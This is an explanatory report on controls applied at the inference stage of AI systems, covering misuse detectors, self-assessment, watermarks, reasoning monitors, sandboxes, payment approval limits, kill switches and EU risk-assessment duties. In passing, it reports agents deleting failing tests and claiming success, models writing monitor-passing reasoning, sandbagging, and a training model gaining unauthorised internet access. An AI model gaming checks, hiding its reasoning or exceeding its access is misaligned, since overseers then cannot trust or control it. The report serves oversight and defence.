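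The overall figures look reassuring only because of how the errors were weighted. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms disrupt users. This weighting is reasonable for a product with many users, but an assessor concerned with cyberattacks would care more that the selected probe missed a quarter of the harmful requests built up over several messages.

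The selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either detector alone, although these estimates are very uncertain. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

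Besides attacks, probes can look for conversations that could lead to significant harm, which a provider could then check more carefully. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer that replaces the model must train and test a new probe. A bank that uses the model through an AI company's servers usually can't build a probe, because it receives only the text and not the activations.

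### The model's assessment of its own conversation

In October 2026 Anthropic described a third kind of detector, called self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each answer the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

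The method takes little computation because the system still has the processed conversation in memory, while a separate classifier would have to process it all again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier, a language model with written instructions, also makes mistakes. If it caught only 90% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught none of the rest, self-assessment's true recall would be about 70%. But self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so its true recall could also be higher.

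According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the skill using example assessments from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then reinforcement learning. In a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. This matters because a provider can't collect examples of every kind of misuse in advance.

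Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking answers in real time. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked knows the attempt failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation each day, and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff. In one case, staff traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single business customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

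O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on the model to check itself. A clever prompt that gets the model to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting conversations, but it is isolated from whatever influenced the main model.

A model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 evaluation of monitoring products, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered over 50%. Having the model assess its own conversations can catch these failures, but a provider still needs an independent detector for conversations the model misjudges.

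### Why most flags are false

As with mistaken refusals, most flags are wrong even at a 1% false-positive rate, because harmful conversations are so rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 78% and 1% from self-assessment. The provider then sends every flagged conversation to a second detector, which catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

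| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After self-assessment | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| After the second detector | 741 | About 1,000 | 43% |

At two minutes each, staff would need about 3,400 hours to read everything that self-assessment flagged, but only 58 hours to read what remained after the second detector. Adding the second detector increases the number of missed cases by 39, to 259.

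This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, so the second wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations that self-assessment has already flagged, the same rate as for other harmless conversations. This is unlikely, because a harmless conversation such as a security teacher's could easily trigger both detectors. In the Google tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless security questions. If the second detector wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless conversations it received, about 10,000 false flags would remain and only 7% of flags would be correct.

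Combining different kinds of detector helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Less correlated scores are not necessarily independent, so a provider should test the second detector on conversations the first has flagged, rather than multiply rates from separate tests.

Grouping flags by account also helps. If flags on a harmless user's conversations were independent, someone with 20 conversations a day would get three or more false flags on about one day in 1,000. A persistent criminal would get far more. But the security teacher's flags are not independent, so the provider should have a person review an account before suspending it.

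Missed cases are harder to measure. In the example, self-assessment leaves 220 harmful conversations among 9.9 million unflagged ones, or one in 45,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would probably find none. Providers therefore measure recall on collections of known attacks or against a stronger classifier, but neither method captures misuse that nobody has yet recognised.

### Rules written by the customer

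Anthropic's classifiers look for the kinds of harm that Anthropic chose. A bank has its own rules, such as not recommending specific investments. It could train a classifier for each rule, but it is usually easier to give a general language model the written rule and the conversation, and ask whether the answer breaks the rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, works this way. When the rule changes, the bank edits the text, and the new version applies to the next answer.

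*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* provides some evidence for using general models. Asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using the specialised products on the market, some of which caught almost none of the harmful questions that users asked directly.

The bank's rule should explain, for example, whether comparing the fees of two funds counts as a recommendation. To test the rule, compliance staff could label 300 real answers and then read every one that the classifier labelled differently. Some disagreements will be classifier errors, and others will arise because staff interpret the rule differently from one another.

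AI agents need rules about their actions as well as their text. *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, from the software company Snowflake, describes a detector that reviews an agent's whole series of steps, including for breaches of a customer's internal controls. In one example, an agent handling a support request retrieves restricted financial data and sends it to someone without permission to read it. The text of the answer might look normal, so the detector also needs the customer's access rules.

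### Marking generated content

The marking required by Article 50 of the AI Act is an inference-stage control, because a system adds the machine-readable marks while it generates content or just afterwards. The marks help other people and their software recognise where the content came from but, unlike a filter, don't stop any content.

Providers can attach a signed record to a file, stating which system made it and when. This is simple to check, but the record disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. For text, a common design uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens and calculates:

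z = (favoured tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

Here n is the length of the text in tokens, and z measures how far the count is from the number expected by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens come from the favoured half, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would reach this count less than once in 50,000 times. A 20-token answer with the same proportion would have 13 favoured tokens. Unmarked text would reach that count about one time in eight, so a short reply from the bank's chatbot would be very hard to identify.

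To show that its marking works, a provider should measure how often the detector finds the mark after ordinary changes, such as cropping an image or rewording a paragraph. It should also measure how often the detector wrongly flags text that people wrote. If a school checked 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector that was wrong 0.1% of the time would identify about 100 of them as machine-written.

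### Reading a model's stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text, which sometimes shows a problem that is not apparent from the answer. For example, a coding agent might write in its reasoning that it will delete the failing tests, then report that all its tests passed.

Researchers are also studying whether models will report such problems themselves. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a tool that lets a model report its own misbehaviour to a monitor without interrupting its work. Each report must quote the model's reasoning, actions or output exactly, which lets ordinary software check that the quoted words exist, even if it can't judge the model's explanation.

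A model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. An assessor can test for this by adding a hint to a set of questions and, where the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If the hint changes 100 answers but the reasoning mentions it in only 60, a monitor that relies on the reasoning would miss the influence in the other 40.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that passes the monitor, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the monitor's result out of the reward. Even then, harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the model behaved properly, though alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate.

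### Privacy

All these detectors process what users write, which may include medical details or business secrets. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment collects no additional data, because Claude has already processed the conversation. However, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, which in the earlier example would include almost 100,000 harmless ones. A second detector therefore saves time and also protects privacy, if the company deletes the conversations that the detector clears.

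Staff can often monitor use without reading individual conversations. In a blog post on Anthropic's methods, Vaudano describes Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Clio automatically checks how much private information its summaries contain. Such summaries can show that a new kind of fraud is spreading, but an investigator would still have to read the original conversations before reporting a particular person.

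Keeping conversations longer helps a provider detect misuse that develops over weeks and apply new detectors to old records, but it also exposes more people if someone steals the data. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company completed an internal report in April 2026 on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. A bank that uses another company's model should find out how long that company keeps flagged conversations and whether its staff can read them, because the bank has its own duties to protect customers' data.

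### Comparison with training-stage controls

If a new kind of misuse appears, a provider can adjust a threshold or a written rule in an inference-stage control the same day. Retraining the main model takes longer and may alter its behaviour in other areas.

The effects of input and output filters are also easier to measure. The provider can run the same requests with a filter on and off, and so directly observe the risk without it. Making the same comparison for filtering training data requires training a second model. Measurements of a filter's effect also remain informative for longer because the filter stays the same until someone changes it, although users may still find new ways around it.

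The main weakness of these controls is that whoever runs the model can remove them. Ansari found that fifteen of twenty inference-stage mechanisms rely on technology that large providers already use, but this readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates. A developer can publish a classifier and watermarking code alongside an open-weight model, and a user can leave them out. Self-assessment has the same weakness because, although the trained skill remains in the weights, somebody has to add the instruction and act on the result.

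Even when the developer does not release the model's weights, requests may reach the model through the developer's app, a cloud company's servers or an internal tool for staff, and each route may have different filters. A risk assessment that relies on a filter should list every route to the model and include tests confirming that the filter works on each one.

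## Limiting who can use a model and what it can do

At the inference stage, access controls limit who can use a model or one of its features, and action controls limit what the model can do with tools and data, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Unlike filters, these controls don't depend on classifying text as harmful, which filters sometimes get wrong. For example, a company that never gives its agent a way to send money does not have to detect every fraudulent payment request.

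### Identity checks and different terms for different customers

The most basic access control is an account, which lets a provider link requests to a customer and cut that customer off. Ansari examined documents from May 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify their business customers and keep records of requests. Anthropic also sometimes collects identity documents or biometric data. These checks are less thorough than the checks banks must run on their customers. Knowing who holds an account doesn't establish what that person intends, and someone can spread a harmful project over many accounts.

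Providers also apply different safeguards to different customers. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can exclude their content from them. This may suit a hospital with confidential records, but it leaves OpenAI's staff less to review if someone there misuses the model. A risk assessment that relies on later review should therefore treat such customers separately. The provider could vet them more carefully or rely more on filters that block answers immediately.

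### Restricted releases of Mythos and Astra

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners through Project Glasswing. According to an article on Mondaq, the model's skill with complex software also made it good at finding security flaws, and even people without security training could reportedly use it to build working attacks. By limiting access, Anthropic wanted to reduce criminal misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

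OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in two steps. In August 2026, before release, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI first tightened the conditions for its own staff to work on the model. In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The generally released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

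| Restriction | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview only for vetted partners | Criminals exploit software flaws before anyone fixes them |
| Isolated environments and limited network and tool access for Astra | The model attacks outside systems during development |
| Stronger protection and encryption of Astra's weights | Someone steals the model and runs it without controls |
| Astra's full cyber capabilities only for a small group | Customers use the model for serious attacks |

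These restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that this work was still on hold on 18 August, eleven days after the announcement. Restricting Mythos also kept it from many defenders who could have used it to find flaws in their own software.

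Restricting access doesn't change the model, so a partner's employee could still misuse Mythos, as could someone who steals a partner's account. Vetted users therefore need monitoring too. Restricting access also becomes less useful once defenders have fixed the flaws or another developer releases a similar model, so an assessment should state what evidence would justify wider access.

A developer's own employees are often the first users, and they may have fewer restrictions than customers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers often test versions without the usual safeguards, which a malicious insider could exploit. Employees can also run into problems without intending harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, took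 unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after adding new tests, further training, closer monitoring and more control for users.

### Permissions and isolated environments

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. One way to enforce this is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the sandbox works for Codex, the company's coding agent. A user who wants to organise photographs could let Codex read and change files in the pictures folder but block its network access so it cannot upload them.

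By default, Codex has no network access and can edit most files in the user's project, but not the settings that control its own permissions. It can also read many files outside the project, because programming tools depend on them, and some of those files may contain passwords or access keys. Codex cannot upload these directly without a network connection, but that protection weakens if the user later allows network access to download software. Because permissions that are safe separately may be unsafe together, an assessor should examine them in combination.

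A sandbox also cannot guarantee that everything the agent does inside it is harmless. For example, the agent might change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intends.

### An agent that prepares payments

Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices and draft payments. The figures in this example are invented. The agent can read the invoices and the list of suppliers, but it can't edit either, and it has no access to the bank account. A separate payment program sends the money after ordinary code has made four checks:

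1. The supplier and account number match the company's list.
2. The amount matches an invoice that the company has not already paid.
3. The payment would not take the total sent to that supplier without approval above €1,000 in 30 days.
4. The payment would not take the total sent to all suppliers without approval above €5,000 that day.

If a draft fails either of the first two checks, the program rejects it. If it fails the third or fourth, an employee has to approve it.

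The third check counts earlier payments, which prevents the agent from avoiding approval by splitting up a large payment. If the rule only required approval for single payments above €1,000, the agent could pay a €4,800 invoice in five instalments of €960. OpenAI similarly argues that developers of long-running agents need to consider what a sequence of actions leads to as well as whether each action is allowed.

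The fourth check limits the damage if something else goes wrong. If a fraudster added 200 false suppliers to the company's list and invoiced €1,000 from each, the first three checks would let the agent pay out €200,000 in a day. With the fourth, the agent could pay out at most €5,000 a day without an employee's approval.

The approval must apply to one exact payment. If the agent later changes the amount or account number, the program should cancel the approval. The employee should also see the original invoice, because the agent's summary may repeat an error in the draft.

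These checks are predictable, and engineers can verify them with ordinary software tests. But they can't show whether the goods arrived, so a €900 invoice for goods that never came would pass all four. The company still needs someone to compare invoices with deliveries.

### Whether a hurried approval counts as oversight

A lower approval limit may not be safer, because more payments need approval and each decision gets less time. Suppose 20 payments a day need approval at a limit of €1,000, and 240 at a limit of €100. An employee with two hours a day for the work would have six minutes for each payment at the higher limit and 30 seconds at the lower one.

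Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The payment agent would probably not be high-risk, but a system that assesses people's credit would be. The duty will apply to such systems from December 2027.

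If a lender gave an employee 30 seconds to approve each credit decision, the approval would probably not count as effective oversight, because the employee could click "reject" but would rarely have time to find a reason to do so. The provider could fairly argue that Article 14 concerns the design of the system and that the lender chose the workload, but the lender has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, and for some systems, careful review of selected cases may be better oversight than a quick look at all of them.

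The lender can test its reviewers by adding 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to their normal work. If they catch only 10, the approval step misses 80% of these errors. The lender can then give the reviewers a similar set with five minutes for each case. If they now catch 40, they need more time. If they still catch only 10, they probably lack the training or information to recognise the errors.

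It is hard to judge the quality of review from the approval rate alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex setting in which a second agent replaces the user as reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The second agent approved 713 of these and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user about the other three. A person who approved all 720 without reading them would have agreed with the second agent 99% of the time.

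Trębacz and colleagues also report that frequent approval requests frustrate users, who then switch to a mode without these restrictions. Asking for approval too often can therefore reduce oversight. With the second agent, the user can consider three requests properly instead of rushing through 720. But nobody examines the 713 approved actions, some of which may be mistakes. A company could have an employee check a random sample, weighted toward actions that would be hard to reverse.

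### Stopping a workload

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this left staff unsure whether they were meant to stop it, and that they shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

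This case is relevant to Article 14 because the reviewer saw the alert promptly, but OpenAI had no working automatic stop and no clear rule for what to do without one. Reviewers who can stop a model also need to know when to do it.

In November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws the permission, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

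OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models so that the stop doesn't depend on the code for individual jobs, which researchers often change. But according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of a job may keep running without the model. A program that the model has already started could then finish its work, and stopping the model does not undo anything it has done.

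The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which made up nearly all of the delay in September. A monitoring system that can stop a job by itself removes the wait for a person, but its false alarms would interrupt harmless research. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

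If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, a design called fail-closed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI applied this first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to other research within days. Failing closed suits research, where an outage mainly delays work. In a hospital, a sudden stop could leave staff without information they need, so the hospital would also need a manual backup procedure.

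### OpenAI's four layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company combines these controls in four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or alert staff.

OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from research to public release.

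| Stage | Who uses the model, and its access | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring, because alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work and can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring |
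| External deployment | Customers use it, in some cases on their own computers | Increasingly, alignment and safeguards in the surrounding system |

In the research stage, sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to get past them. It concluded from July's Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and then adopted this arrangement. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools.

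The risks change when employees start using a model, because it needs wider access to do useful work. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says that monitoring at this stage focuses on attempts to get around restrictions, data leaks, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations. A sandbox cannot prevent all of this, because an agent that can use Slack for its work could also post confidential information there.

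OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. A model that passed while confined to a sandbox therefore needs a new review before employees connect it to company systems.

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not commit the company to involving the group every time. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, the group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees the decisions.

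Research jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. These safety cases may be less rigorous than the name suggests, because in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as something the company was still working towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines, which include an automatic pause and an alert to a person on call, cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

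Relying more on alignment in the later stages requires good evidence that the model is aligned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes tests of whether agents ignore explicit refusals or exceed their permissions. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The tests can therefore help OpenAI compare models, but they don't reliably estimate how often a model will ignore a warning in real use.

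The layers can also fail together, just as two detectors can. If training taught a model to cheat and to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning, both alignment and monitoring would weaken.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

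### How ready these controls are

Ansari rated the readiness of twenty inference-stage mechanisms in September 2026. A mechanism counted as "currently deployable" if a major provider already used the underlying technology commercially.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Currently deployable | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | 1 near-term, 1 speculative |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | 1 near-term, 2 need research |
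| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | None |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Most of the controls in this section, such as customer access limits, sandboxes and off-switches, belong to the enforcement group. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed with the first rating on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. If the second rater was right about both, the total would be 13 instead of 15.

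The rating shows that the technology exists, but not that it would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. Ansari assessed that resistance separately for twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company running the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds on it.

| Control | Adequate | Partly adequate | Inadequate | Not applicable |
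|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits for each customer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Limits on the number of requests | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Rules that code checks before an agent acts | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool permissions and sandboxes | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Off-switches | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

None of these controls is adequate against more than three of the twelve. The readiness ratings assume that a cooperative company runs the model and that its users have low or medium capability. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

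The controls on the payment agent depend on the cooperation of the company that uses it. The company also runs the payment program, so it could raise the €1,000 limit or remove the approval step, and the model's provider might never know. An auditor who tested the program in March could not assume that the same rules applied in April. Special hardware can produce a cryptographic record of which software ran, but Ansari rates this as near-term, and none of the four providers offers it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. For now, the auditor would need to inspect the payment program again and compare its settings with the record of payments.

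## What a pre-deployment risk assessment decides

A provider has to decide which of these controls a model needs and whether the model will be safe enough to release with them. For the most capable general-purpose models, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure for making both decisions. A provider that signs the Code must complete the full procedure at least once before it puts a model on the market, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence that the provider complies with the AI Act.

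### The Code's procedure, step by step

Suppose a provider has trained a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Include four risks that the Code names, and look for others | The provider lists cyber offence, one of the four |
| Write scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | Criminals with ordinary computer skills use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records |
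| Gather outside information | Study sources such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews | Past attacks on hospitals show which steps needed an expert |
| Evaluate the model | Run state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that could reveal unexpected behaviour | With its safeguards removed, the model breaks into 17 of 50 simulated networks, or 34% |
| Model the risk | Trace the paths from the model to the harm | The break-in is the step where criminals most need help |
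| Estimate the risk | Judge its probability and severity | The provider rates an attack as likely and its impact as high |
| Apply the acceptance criteria | Compare the results with limits set in advance, adding a safety margin | The model falls into the third of four tiers |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The provider lacks a control that the third tier requires, so it does not release the model |
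| Add controls and assess again | Repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps | The provider adds the missing control and starts a second round |

The other three risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

The provider sets the tiers in its framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. In the example, the tiers depend on the share of simulated networks the model can break into: under 10%, 10% to 40%, 40% to 80%, and over 80%. The second tier requires a classifier that blocks help with attacks. The third also requires the provider to offer the model's full cyber abilities only to vetted customers.

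A result of 34% would put the model in the second tier, but the provider also has to apply a safety margin. After earlier releases, outside testers got results up to 10 percentage points higher than the provider's own, so the provider adds 10 points. The resulting 44% puts the model in the third tier. The provider has a classifier but no system for vetting customers.

In the second round, the provider should test whether people with false identities can pass the vetting. It should also check that hospitals' security staff can still get help, because shutting them out could make hospitals easier to attack.

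The Code does not set the size of the margin, but it requires providers to consider three sources of error: changes in the risk after the assessment, such as those from improved capabilities; weaknesses in the assessment itself; and controls that people get around or switch off. The 10 points in the example cover only weak testing, so the provider would need to add more for the other two.

Providers may express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", but their risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. These requirements make providers plan controls for the next model before it exists.

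The decision also covers further development and the provider's own use of the model, so a finding of unacceptable risk can stop training as well as release. If the model is already on the market, the provider may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, and qualified independent evaluators must normally take part. A provider can go without them if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evidence as additional uncertainty.

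### The controls that the Code lists

Measure 5.1 of the Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations but doesn't sort them by stage. Most can be sorted with the test from the first section, whether a control changes the model's weights.

| Mitigation | Stage |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Training |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | Inference |
| Changing the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse | Training |
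| Staging access, for example by starting with vetted users or withholding the weights | Inference |
| Offering other companies tools to reduce the risk | Usually inference, for example a published classifier |
| Techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Either, depending on whether they change the weights |
| Techniques for safe interaction between AI agents, such as identification and incident monitoring | Inference |
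| Emerging techniques, such as making a model's reasoning more transparent | Either |

None of these measures is compulsory, but the ones a provider chooses must be appropriate for how it releases the model and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A provider that plans to publish the model's weights would therefore have to reduce the risk mainly through training or by delaying publication.

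### Comparing the protected model with the fully elicited model

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report must compare the risk when controls are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. To elicit a model, testers try to bring out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or allowing it more computing time. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model.

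Suppose two models each complete 1% of harmful test tasks with every control switched on. When testers fully elicit the models' capabilities, one completes 2% and the other 60%. The first model is safe mainly because it can't do the tasks, so a broken filter would change little. The second depends almost entirely on its controls, so anyone who stole its weights or found a reliable jailbreak would have a dangerous tool. A report that gave only the 1% figures would make the two models look equally safe.

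The comparison also determines how much testing the controls need. Under the Code, the more an acceptance decision depends on a control, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against deliberate attack. The second model's filters therefore need much more testing than the first model's.

Without elicitation, testers may mistake refusal for inability. A model that refuses nearly every question about pathogens will score badly on a biology test even if it could answer correctly. The Code therefore requires that evaluators have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model sandbagged in the elicited test, the provider would underestimate both the model's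 capability and how much its safety depends on controls.

Data filtering fits this comparison poorly because a helpful-only version of a model trained on filtered data still lacks the removed knowledge. The assessment therefore registers the filter's effect as low capability rather than as a working control. That description is accurate only while attackers can't restore the knowledge, so the elicitation should include the fine-tuning attacks described earlier.

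### Assessments of systems, uses and data

Other assessments cover different things, so completing one rarely replaces another.

| Assessment | What it covers | Who carries it out | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's systemic risk assessment | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | To decide whether to proceed |
| Risk management under Article 9 of the AI Act | A high-risk system | The system's provider | To choose measures and reach an acceptable residual risk |
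| Fundamental-rights impact assessment, Article 27 | A particular use of a high-risk system | Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score credit | To identify who could suffer harm and plan a response |
| Data-protection impact assessment, GDPR | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | To judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and to protect people |
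| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation's handling of AI risks | Any organisation, voluntarily | To govern, map, measure and manage those risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Any organisation, voluntarily | To set up processes that an outside auditor can certify |

Article 9 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add suitable controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

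The provider of a credit-scoring system might first remove a variable, such as a postcode, that reveals an applicant's ethnic background, and then add a check that sends unusual cases to a person. Finally, it would tell lenders that it had not tested the system on applicants with no borrowing history. Telling lenders this would not be enough if the provider had not considered the first two measures.

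Putting design first can mean choosing a control that isn't applied at the training stage. Leaving out a payment tool that an agent doesn't need, for example, is a design choice that changes no weights. The Code has no equivalent order, and its eight mitigations are unranked examples.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A lender's own assessment has to cover the rest, such as staff at a branch routinely ignoring the warnings. Once the high-risk rules apply, a lender covered by Article 27 must complete its fundamental-rights assessment before it first uses the system. It can build on its data-protection assessment to do this. If the data-protection assessment finds that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the lender must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

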